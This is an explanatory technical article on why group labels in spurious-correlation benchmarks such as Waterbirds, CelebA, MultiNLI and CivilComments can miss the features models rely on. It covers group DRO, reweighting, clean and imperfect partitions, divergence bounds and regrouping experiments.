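# Why group labels in benchmark datasets miss the spurious correlations that models learn

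## Groups, group labels and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the class that a model has to predict and a property of the input that the task is not about. A classifier for cows and camels may rely on the colour of the ground, because most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals that had learned to detect the metal token technicians place on the patient. The token's position in the image differs between hospitals. Models that rely on such correlations score well on data that resemble the training set but fail where the correlation no longer holds.

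Since about 2019, much of the research on this problem has used a handful of benchmark datasets in which each example has a group label as well as a class. The group label records a combination of the class and one suspected property, such as "waterbird in front of land". Some training methods use these labels to improve how the model does on rare combinations, and researchers use them at test time to report how it does on its worst combination. Both uses depend on someone having suspected the right property and recorded it correctly. Otherwise, training can even out the recorded groups while the model keeps relying on the spurious correlation.

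### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to classify the bird in each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A rule that uses only the background, which is the spurious feature, therefore gets 95% of the training images right.

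An image is an aligned example if its background is associated with the correct class, and a conflicting example if it is associated with the wrong one, as with a gull in front of a forest.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to stop a model from relying on the background. It searches for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the true class. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, so misclassifying all of them lowers training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

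Sagawa and colleagues measured the result on a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned general visual features from other photographs. After ordinary training, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted every training image perfectly, including the 56 rare ones, so the weakness appeared only on new images. When they repeated the experiment with a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stops the network from fitting every training image, the weakness also appeared in training. Accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

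### Attributes, groups and the score for the worst group

An attribute is a property of each example other than its class, such as the type of background in a photo of a bird. An attribute is labelled if the dataset gives its value for every example, and unlabelled otherwise. A group is a set of examples that a training method or an evaluation treats as a unit. In most of this literature, each group is one combination of a class and a value of the labelled attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups.

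*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines groups more generally. Every example has an input x, a class y and a list of attributes, and a function h maps the attributes and the class to a group. The function could use only the class, or only an attribute such as a patient's demographic group, and each version produces a different research problem. Whoever prepares the dataset chooses h, since nothing in the data determines it.

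Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately on the test examples of each labelled group. It is the standard score in this field, but it is less reliable than average accuracy because it is often based on few examples. In one comparison by Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, while the standard deviation for average accuracy was 0.2 points. They reduced this problem in Waterbirds, whose images they made themselves, by putting half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets. When reporting average accuracy, they weighted the groups by their proportions in the training set.

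### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average in ordinary training with a maximum over groups. In the notation of Sagawa and colleagues, who adapted it to large neural networks, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and the expectation is its average over the training examples in group g. The inner maximum is the highest average loss of any group, and the outer minimum is taken over the parameters to make that loss as low as possible. On Waterbirds, a model that classifies by background has a low loss on landbirds in front of land and a high loss on waterbirds in front of land. The high loss determines the value of the objective, regardless of the group's size.

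The same objective also applies when the mix of groups at test time is unknown and could be all waterbirds on land, all landbirds on water or anything between. The loss under any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst group. Minimising that group's loss therefore also minimises the loss under the worst mix. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) still starts from this worst-mix form, with one adjustable weight per group in place of the maximum.

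Those weights are what make the method practical. Recomputing every group's loss on the whole dataset before each update would be slow, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight q for each group, with all weights adding up to one, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with equal probability, and draw one training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size. A high loss raises the weight noticeably, a loss near zero hardly at all.
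3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model's parameters by gradient descent on the same example, with the size of the step scaled by the group's new weight.

As an invented example, suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25 each, η is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to about 0.305, then falls to 0.289 after the division, while the other three drop to 0.237 each. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 would have raised its group's weight only from 0.25 to 0.252. Over many rounds, groups with high losses gain weight, the model takes larger steps on their examples, and their losses fall. In practice, the algorithm uses small batches rather than single examples.

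An earlier version of the algorithm trained only on whichever group was worst at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. For convex losses, which have a single valley, they proved that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works on them is empirical. Its running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

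Even with accurate group labels, group DRO can fail when a large network drives the loss on every training example close to zero, because no group then has a high loss to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to completion on CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. The method needs a strong penalty on the parameters or early stopping, so that the network cannot fit every example and training has to trade off the losses of different groups. With such settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% under ordinary training to 91.4% under group DRO on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it rose from 66.4% to 77.7% with the language model BERT. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. These are early results on models that are small by present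 standards, but they set the pattern for most later comparisons.

A simpler alternative is reweighting, which changes how much each group or example counts in training, either by weighting the loss or by changing how often examples are sampled. In the same comparison, sampling equally from each group throughout training gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for non-convex losses.

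The group label affects the model only during training, by determining which examples share a weight. The model never receives the label as an input. If two images have the same group label, their weights rise and fall together, even if one is easy for the model to classify and the other is impossible.

### Where the labels of the standard benchmarks come from

Four datasets account for much of the evidence. The counts below are those of Yang and colleagues.

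| Dataset | Class to predict | Labelled attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | land or water background | 4,795 | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | male or female | 162,770 | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word or none | 206,175 | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) |
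| CivilComments | toxic or not | mentions of eight identities | 148,304 | 31,282 (21.1%) | 1,003 (0.7%) |

Only Waterbirds had its attribute built in from the start. Sagawa and colleagues chose the background because earlier work had found object recognition models relying on it. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and natural lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. Birds are classed by species, with seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes counted as waterbirds, and all the rest as landbirds. The background label is the category of the original scene photograph, and no one assigned it by looking at the finished picture.

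Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, assembled CelebA to train systems that recognise facial attributes, not to study spurious correlations. It has 202,599 images, each labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes, such as a pointy nose, an oval face and a hat. How these labels were assigned is poorly documented. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), an audit that found errors in them, could quote only one sentence from the dataset's creators, which credits "a professional labeling company". *Fairness GAN* (2018) reports that the labellers were fifty paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China over three months.

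Years later, Sagawa and colleagues used two of the forty columns, with blond hair as the class and male as the attribute, and left the other 38 unused. They chose this pair because models can learn associations between a class and demographic information. The correlation is strong. According to Bell and Wang, women make up 95% of the blond people in the dataset. Blond men are the rarest group.

In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and some of their word choices correlate with the class. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) measured how much more often each word occurs with each class than expected by chance, and found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues used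 these four words to define the negation attribute. A program marked an example as having negation if any of the four appeared in the hypothesis, so a hypothesis with "not" or "didn't" but none of the four counts as having no negation.

In MultiNLI, models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), even though entailment pairs with a negation word are the rarest group. Group size is only a rough guide to where a model will fail, so finding worst-group accuracy requires measuring accuracy on every group.

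CivilComments is a collection of nearly two million online comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, released in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The class label is toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content likely to drive someone out of a conversation. Earlier toxicity models had learned to treat words such as "gay" and "muslim" as toxic in themselves, because abusive comments so often contain them. Crowd raters therefore marked which identities a comment refers to, but only for 450,000 of the comments.

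The version most researchers use comes from *WILDS* (2020), a suite of datasets with realistic differences between training and test data. It records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. One comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. The model's accuracy is measured separately on the toxic and harmless comments that mention each identity, and the score is the lowest of these sixteen accuracies. A common, coarser variant records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, which gives four groups when combined with whether the comment is toxic.

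### What counts as spurious

Calling the background, gender or a mention of religion "spurious" is a judgment about the task. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect cause and effect, but only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang surveyed relied on a causal definition. The largest share, 126, called a correlation spurious if it fails to generalise to new data, while 104 called it spurious if it is not relevant to the task, 80 if using it does harm, and 53 if a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

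A feature can count as spurious for one reason but not for another. Abuse is aimed at minorities more often than at others, so the link between identity words and toxicity is stable, and a model that uses it may well generalise. The link is still spurious in the sense of harm, because such a model is more likely to label innocent mentions of those groups as toxic. In Waterbirds, its creators judged the background irrelevant, but someone building an identification aid for birdwatchers might reasonably treat a lake behind the bird as evidence. In CelebA, the objection is that gender is a sensitive attribute, although, as Bell and Wang remark, a hair-colour classifier that uses it is unlikely to do much representational harm.

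Yang and colleagues use another definition. They reserve "spurious correlation" for an attribute value that is much more common with one class than it is overall, and use "attribute imbalance" when some values are just scarce. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA as containing spurious correlations, but not MultiNLI or CivilComments. Excluding MultiNLI is surprising, since researchers in this area began studying its negation words precisely because they predict one class.

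Group labels are chosen before training begins. They reflect someone's view of which features a model should not use, and they leave out any feature that person had no view on or that the dataset had no column for.

### Three kinds of annotation gap

An annotation gap is any difference between the groups a dataset labels and the groups needed to isolate the spurious features a model uses. There are three kinds of gap, and they need different remedies.

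The simplest case is an attribute that nobody labelled. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* lists other giveaways besides negation. Crowd workers who had to contradict a sentence about some activity often wrote that the person was sleeping, so "sleeping" also predicts contradiction. The paper adds that workers had many different habits and that no single word is very frequent. Of these habits, the standard MultiNLI group labels record only negation. Each of the six groups may contain hypotheses with and without "sleeping", and group DRO cannot weight the two separately. Worst-group accuracy also misses failures on the few "sleeping" hypotheses that are not contradictions, because it averages them with the other examples in their groups.

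Even when a dataset records the right attribute, some of its labels may be wrong or the true answer may be unclear. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds images whose background contains both land and water. Group DRO requires each image to belong to exactly one group, so Ghosal and Li replace the single label with a probability for each group. Errors have the largest effect on the rarest group. If ten of the roughly one thousand waterbirds on water were mislabelled "land", the group "waterbirds on water" would lose about 1% of its members, but the mislabelled images would make up 15% of the group "waterbirds on land". A model that relies on the background would find these images easy, so its measured loss on waterbirds on land would be too low.

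Even when every label is correct, groups can also be too coarse or based on the wrong attributes. For example, a model might treat mentions of Muslims as toxic and mentions of Christians as harmless, but the merged version of CivilComments puts all harmless comments that mention any identity in one group, so its accuracy would average the two. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild mismatch between the group labels and the spurious attribute on CelebA. They replaced the male attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes as distractors, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the exact attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. That is encouraging, but lipstick must track gender closely in celebrity photographs, and an attribute less correlated with gender would have been a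 harder test.

In a clean partition, each group contains only one combination of class and spurious attribute values. The four Waterbirds groups form a clean partition if their labels are correct. An imperfect partition has groups that mix these combinations in a way that no weighting of whole groups can remove the correlation.

The boundaries between the three kinds depend on what the model has learned. For example, a MultiNLI hypothesis that contains "not" but none of the four listed words is labeled "no negation". That label is wrong if the model reacts to negation in general, but right if it reacts only to the four words.

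Some failures lie outside all three. Jo and colleagues point out that a small group in the training data may not represent the same group in later data. A model can therefore fail on new images of waterbirds on land even when every label is correct and the groups are divided correctly. Better annotation would not fix this problem, which Jo and colleagues treat as separate from imperfect partitions and from datasets with several spurious features.

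## Theory: which correlations reweighting groups can remove

Giving a group more weight in training changes how much its examples count, but not what the group contains. If 90% of the images in a group show bamboo, 90% still do after the group's weight doubles. Whether group weights can remove a spurious correlation therefore depends on how the labels divide the data. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, gave the first formal account of when group DRO can and cannot remove spurious correlations. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built on that account to calculate how much of a known bias each choice of groups can remove.

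### The distributions that group weights can reach

Group DRO prepares a model for a set of possible test distributions, namely all mixtures of the labelled groups. In the notation of Sagawa and colleagues, this set is

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1\Big\}$$

where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g and q_g is its weight. They chose groups in order to keep the set small. A broader set, such as all distributions within some distance of the training data, would cover more kinds of change. It would also include implausible ones, and a model that prepares for those becomes too cautious.

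Zhou and colleagues compare this set with a target, the "ideal" distribution, which contains data from every condition that could arise, including cows in deserts and camels in green pastures. Let 𝒜 be the set of values that the spurious attributes can take and 𝒴 the set of classes. The ideal distribution gives every combination of the two the same weight:

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}p(x\mid y,a)$$

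Under this distribution, the background gives no information about the animal. Equal weights are not necessary for this, since any distribution in which class and attribute are independent has the same property, even one with nine cows for every camel.

If the ideal distribution is one of the mixtures in 𝒬, the worst-case loss that group DRO minimises is an upper bound on the model's loss on that distribution. If the ideal distribution lies outside 𝒬, group DRO gives no such bound. The model may still do well on it, but the training objective does not ensure that.

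### Clean and imperfect partitions, formally

Zhou and colleagues call a partition clean if it has |𝒜| × |𝒴| groups and each group contains examples with only one pair (a, y). Giving each group the same weight then recovers the ideal distribution. With several spurious attributes, a clean partition needs a group for every combination of attribute values and class. Two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes make 2,048 groups, nearly half as many as Waterbirds has training images. Many of these groups would be empty, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples.

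In an imperfect partition, the groups contain examples with several different pairs (a, y), and no set of group weights recovers the ideal distribution. Mixed groups alone do not make a partition imperfect. Suppose a dataset has as many waterbirds as landbirds, 95% of each appear on their usual background, and the images are split into an aligned group with the usual background and a conflicting group with the other one. Both groups contain both kinds of bird and both backgrounds, yet giving each group half the total weight makes every combination of bird and background exactly 25% of the weighted data.

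For their own method, Zhou and colleagues used a variant of group DRO that caps each group's weight at its share of the training data divided by a constant α. They set α to 0.2 for clean partitions, so a group can count at most five times its natural share. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, so their weight can reach only about 4.3%, far below the 25% that the ideal distribution requires. The capped variant still did about as well in the experiments on clean partitions as the version without a cap. Reaching the ideal distribution is therefore enough for the guarantee, but it does not seem necessary for much of the benefit.

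### A partition that no weights can repair

Zhou and colleagues constructed an example with two groups of equal size to show that an imperfect partition can make group DRO fail completely. The class Y and a spurious attribute S are both binary (0 or 1), and S tends to equal Y in the training data as a whole. The table gives the make-up of each group, assuming that S is 0 for half of the group's examples.

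| Combination | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, Y = 0 (aligned) | 25% | 50% |
| S = 0, Y = 1 (conflicting) | 25% | 0% |
| S = 1, Y = 0 (conflicting) | 0% | 25% |
| S = 1, Y = 1 (aligned) | 50% | 25% |

Let q be the weight of group 1 and 1 − q the weight of group 2. Among examples with S = 0, half of those in group 1 and none of those in group 2 have Y = 1. Among examples with S = 1, all of those in group 1 and half of those in group 2 do. In the mixture, this gives

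$$P(Y=1\mid S=0)=0.5q,\qquad P(Y=1\mid S=1)=q+0.5(1-q)=0.5+0.5q$$

The difference between the two is 0.5 for every value of q. Changing the weights makes one class more common overall, but S remains as informative about the class as before.

The reason is that each group combines conflicting examples of one kind with aligned examples of the other. To weaken the link between S = 1 and Y = 1, training must put more weight on examples with S = 1 and Y = 0, which occur only in group 2. But half of group 2 has S = 0 and Y = 0, so upweighting the group also strengthens the link between S = 0 and Y = 0.

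Group DRO would not change the weights, because both groups have the same loss under a model that predicts Y = S. That model is right on 75% of each group but gets every conflicting example wrong.

The gap stays at 0.5 because S = 0 makes up the same share of both groups. If the shares differ, the gap changes with q, but it can reach zero only if all the examples with S = 0 come from group 1 and all those with S = 1 come from group 2.

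Alloula and colleagues call this way of constructing groups "somewhat unrealistic", and few annotators would group data this way by accident. Zhou and colleagues argue that imperfect partitions are common because labels for spurious attributes are expensive, and researchers often have only rough groups based on data sources or automatic clustering. That is plausible, but such groups may not conflict as neatly as the two in this example. The example proves that reweighting groups can fail to remove a spurious correlation, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO, also changes the weights of individual examples within a group.

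### How much of a bias a grouping can remove

Real groupings often fall between these extremes, so a measure of distance is useful. Alloula and colleagues define a distribution over three yes-or-no variables: the class Y, an attribute A that predicts it, and a second attribute S that does not. They modelled it on chest X-rays, where S is the patient's sex and A is whether devices are visible in the image. Each combination of Y and S makes up a quarter of the data, so the two are independent. A matches Y in 95% of the examples with S = 0 and in 80% of those with S = 1, or 87.5% overall. In the unbiased test distribution, all eight combinations of Y, S and A are equally common.

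On data like the training set, a model that predicts Y = A would be right 95% of the time when S = 0 and 80% when S = 1. Anyone with labels for S would notice the difference and might well try to fix it by balancing the data on S and Y. That would change nothing, because the four combinations of S and Y are already equally common.

The next table shows the shares of the eight combinations when the chosen groups get equal weights. Each row covers two combinations, one for each class, that have the same share.

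| | Training data | Reweighted by (S, Y) | Reweighted by (A, Y) | Reweighted by (Y, S, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, A matches Y | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| S = 0, A differs from Y | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, A matches Y | 20.00% | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, A differs from Y | 5.00% | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |
| Divergence from unbiased | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

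The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With u for the unbiased shares and p for the reweighted ones, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i\ln\frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

Every u is 0.125. Since each row of the table stands for two combinations, the sum for the training data reduces to a quarter of four logarithms:

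$$\tfrac14\Big[\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2375}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.0125}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.05}\Big]=\tfrac14(-0.642+2.303-0.470+0.916)=0.527$$

After reweighting by (A, Y), it is

$$\tfrac14\Big[\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.1357}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.05}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.1143}+\ln\tfrac{0.125}{0.2}\Big]=\tfrac14(-0.082+0.916+0.090-0.470)=0.113$$

These results match the published figures. Alloula and colleagues print the formula with the two distributions in the opposite order, KL(p‖u), which would give 0.344 and 0.098. The ranking of these groupings is the same either way.

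Better weights could not lower the 0.113. For any grouping, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_g u_g\ln\frac{u_g}{w_g}+\sum_g u_g\,\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot\mid g)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid g)\big)$$

Here w_g is the weight of group g and u_g is the group's share of the unbiased distribution. The first sum measures how far the group weights are from those shares, and is zero when they are equal. The second depends only on the contents of each group, which group weights cannot change. For the groups (A, Y), the first sum contributes 0.413 of the 0.527, and the remaining 0.113 cannot be removed by reweighting. For groups based on (S, Y), on Y, S or A alone, or on random assignment, all of the 0.527 comes from the second sum.

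The split also explains two less obvious results. Sorting the examples only by whether A matches Y gives a divergence of 0.113, the same as using the four (A, Y) groups, because the two classes are already balanced. Dividing each (S, Y) group in two at random leaves the divergence at 0.527, because the halves have the same make-up as the whole. More groups help only if they separate examples that differ in the spurious attribute.

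Random errors in the labels do less damage than labelling the wrong attribute. When Alloula and colleagues replaced half of the (A, Y) labels at random, equal group weights still reduced the divergence to 0.189. The rare groups then contain many misplaced examples, but they still have a higher proportion of conflicting examples than the rest of the data. Putting extra weight on them makes up for most of the dilution, and the best weights reduce the divergence to 0.118.

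*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) gives a related guarantee for fairness constraints. If a model satisfies a constraint on mislabelled groups, it can violate that constraint on the true groups only by a limited amount, as long as each mislabelled group is close to the true one. The paper measures closeness by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the two groups. The guarantee protects large groups better than small ones, because the same few labelling errors change the make-up of a small group much more.

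### What remains after balancing on the right attribute

Reweighting by (A, Y) makes the class and the spurious attribute independent, but a divergence of 0.113 remains. Alloula and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between S and Y that the reweighting introduces. With the probabilities they give, however, S and Y are still independent after reweighting, because the two classes remain equally common in each half of the data (S = 0 and S = 1).

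A dependence involving all three variables remains. After reweighting, A matches Y in 73% of the examples with S = 0 but only 36% of those with S = 1. These tendencies cancel out across the whole dataset. A model that uses both attributes could still follow A when S = 0 and predict the opposite of A when S = 1, and it would be right 67% of the time without using any feature relevant to the task.

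A network may not learn such a rule, which is more complicated than following A alone. But the example shows that two attributes can jointly predict the class even when neither does alone, so checking each attribute separately for a correlation with the class would miss this relationship.

### When group proportions are not the whole problem

The calculation requires the unbiased distribution, including the shares of combinations that involve the spurious attribute. Someone with labels only for S and Y would find that each of the four combinations makes up 25% of both the training and test data. The divergence over those labels is zero, so the dataset would look unbiased. The measure can therefore rank groupings once the spurious attribute is known, but it cannot reveal an attribute that nobody has labelled. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom have this knowledge in practice.

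Both papers also assume that training and test data differ only in how common each combination is, so waterbirds on land must look the same in both datasets. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) drops this assumption and treats the distribution within each group as uncertain too.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which balancing is enough. Balancing weights each example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), where Y is the class and Z is the labelled attribute, which makes Y and Z independent. With two equally common classes, two equally common backgrounds and 95% of the images aligned, aligned images get a weight of about 0.53 and conflicting images get a weight of 10.

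Balancing then yields a model that is accurate and does equally well however Y and Z are correlated at test time, if the following two conditions hold:

- Among examples with the same value of Z, the parts of the input that Z influences are unrelated to the class and to the features the task is about.
- Among examples of the same class, the features the task is about are unrelated to Z.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also explain why a labelled attribute can sometimes substitute for an unlabelled one. If an unlabelled feature predicts the class only through its link with Z, making Z independent of the class also removes the feature's correlation with the class. Any separate link between the feature and the class remains.

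To test this, Schrouff and colleagues added a strip of red or blue noise to MNIST's images of handwritten digits, so that the colour correlated with the class. Balancing on the colour raised a small image network's accuracy on its worst group from 38.0% to 83.6%. They then added a second spurious feature that the group labels did not record, a green cross whose position also correlated with the class. When they balanced only on the colour, the worst group's accuracy was 55.5%.

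Another of their tests shows that balancing can fail even when there is only one attribute and its labels are correct. The noise had one colour if both Y and Z were 0, and the other colour otherwise. Balancing made Y and Z independent, but images with the first colour still always belonged to class 0. Accuracy on the worst group was 0%. The partition by Y and Z was clean in the sense of Zhou and colleagues, and equal weights would recover their ideal distribution. Balancing still failed because the noise colour depended on the class as well as on the attribute, a dependence absent from the test data. Photographs may contain milder versions of this problem, such as when an animal's fur colour varies with its habitat.

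Balancing can also reduce accuracy when the input causes the class. Schrouff and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, which depends on what the review says. They added one of two artificial endings to common words, and these endings served as Z. When the model was trained on data balanced only by class, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 55.8% once the endings no longer correlated with the class. Balancing on both class and ending prevented the drop, but the model reached only 58.3%. In such tasks, balancing introduces a new dependence between the attribute and the useful parts of the text.

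### From distance to error

To connect the divergence to a model's accuracy, Alloula and colleagues use an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{unbiased}}(h)\le \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here h is the model, and the two errors are its error rates on the unbiased and the reweighted training distributions. For groups (S, Y), the square root is 0.51, which makes the bound uninformative when two classes are equally common, because random guessing has an error rate of 0.5. The square root is 0.24 for groups (A, Y) and zero for groups defined by all three variables. The bound comes from total variation, and calculating the total variation directly gives tighter values of 0.375 for (S, Y) and 0.171 for (A, Y).

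Even a tight bound only sets an upper limit on the error, and the actual error depends on what the model learns. For example, a model that ignores A and recognises the disease from the lungs does equally well under every grouping.

Alloula and colleagues argue that differences in the bound come mainly from the divergence, because all their models reached a similarly low training error. But the bound concerns error on the whole distribution that the training examples come from. Error on the two can differ widely for rare groups, as on Waterbirds, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same warning about group DRO.

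The divergence correlates strongly with test performance, between 0.73 and 0.97 depending on the dataset and method. But six of the fifteen groupings have a divergence of 0.527, eight lie between 0.113 and 0.189, and one is at zero, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between groupings that separate aligned from conflicting examples and groupings that do not. It is weaker evidence that small differences in divergence matter.

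Group DRO also does not search for the weights that minimise the divergence, and Alloula and colleagues note that it may not reach them. *MixMax* (2024) establishes an exact link between group DRO and training on a single well-chosen mixture, but only if the model can be any bounded function. The argument does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

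Zhou and colleagues show that if the class depends on the full input in the same way in the training and ideal distributions, and the training distribution covers every input that the ideal one does, then the same features best predict the class under both. With unlimited data, ordinary training could therefore find those features without reweighting. Real training sets cover only some of the possible inputs, so the value of a good mixture depends on how many conflicting examples there are and how the network learns from them, which the divergence doesn't account for.

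### Whether omitting a group can do harm

Omitting a group from group DRO could make a model perform worse on that group than ordinary training would. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proved that every dataset divided into groups has at least one group for which this risk arises unless ordinary training already solves the problem that remains after the omission. When ordinary training doesn't solve it, some solution of that problem has a higher expected loss on the omitted group than ordinary training has.

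The proof uses the fact that ordinary training minimises a weighted average of the group losses. Any solution with different group losses must therefore be worse on at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. Suppose the group DRO solution for all groups has different losses from ordinary training, and omit a group on which it is worse. If this allows a lower worst-case loss on the remaining groups, the new solution must be at least as bad on the omitted group as the old one was, because otherwise it would have beaten the old solution on the full problem. If the worst-case loss stays the same, the old solution is still optimal, and it is already worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

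The result does not mean that every omitted group is harmed, as Gourabathina and colleagues state. The group in this argument cannot be the one on which ordinary training does worst, because group DRO with all groups would not have raised that group's loss. It is more likely to be a majority group, such as landbirds on land, whose accuracy group DRO lowers slightly to improve the others.

They also ran a simulation in which the damage was large. Two artificial features predicted the class in opposite ways in the known groups and the omitted group. With one known group and an omitted group a fifth of its size, a linear classifier's accuracy on the omitted group was 84.9% after ordinary training and 49.1% after group DRO. But their version of group DRO gave the omitted examples no weight. An unlabelled attribute usually occurs in several of the labelled groups, as "sleeping" does in MultiNLI,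 so the affected examples keep some influence on training and the harm may be smaller.

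## Experiments that regroup or mislabel the same data

Theory shows which mixtures of groups reweighting can reach, but not how much accuracy a network loses when the groups are wrong. To measure this loss, Zhou and colleagues and later Alloula and colleagues kept the same training examples and changed only the group labels they gave the training method. For each dataset, they tested all the models on the same groups, so the differences in accuracy come from the group labels used in training or from chance.

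### Groups designed to conflict

In early work from 2021, Zhou and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on CelebA and the language model RoBERTa on two text datasets, with five runs per experiment. Both models are small by present standards. For each dataset, the researchers compared a clean partition with an imperfect one.

On CelebA, the clean partition has the usual four groups of hair colour and gender. For the imperfect partition, they divided the same 162,770 images into two groups:

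| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

Correcting a model that associates men with dark hair requires giving more weight to blond men, who are all in group 2. But raising that group's weight also raises the weight of 48,749 dark-haired women, 35 for every blond man. Since 97% of the people in group 2 have dark hair, the extra weight favors predicting dark hair even more. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with the clean groups and 42.9% with these two groups, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training.

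Group DRO might not raise the weight of group 2. A model that misclassified 60% of the blond men and nobody else would still be right on 98.4% of the group, so the group's average loss would be low.

Zhou and colleagues are right that group weights cannot repair this partition if the target is their ideal distribution, in which all four combinations are equally common. But weights can remove the correlation between gender and hair color. If each image in group 2 counts 4.7 times as much as an image in group 1, 8.3% of the men and 8.3% of the women are blond. Blond men would still make up less than 2% of the weighted data, compared with 25% when the clean groups are weighted equally. The poor result on CelebA therefore reflects both the conflict between the groups and the rarity of blond men.

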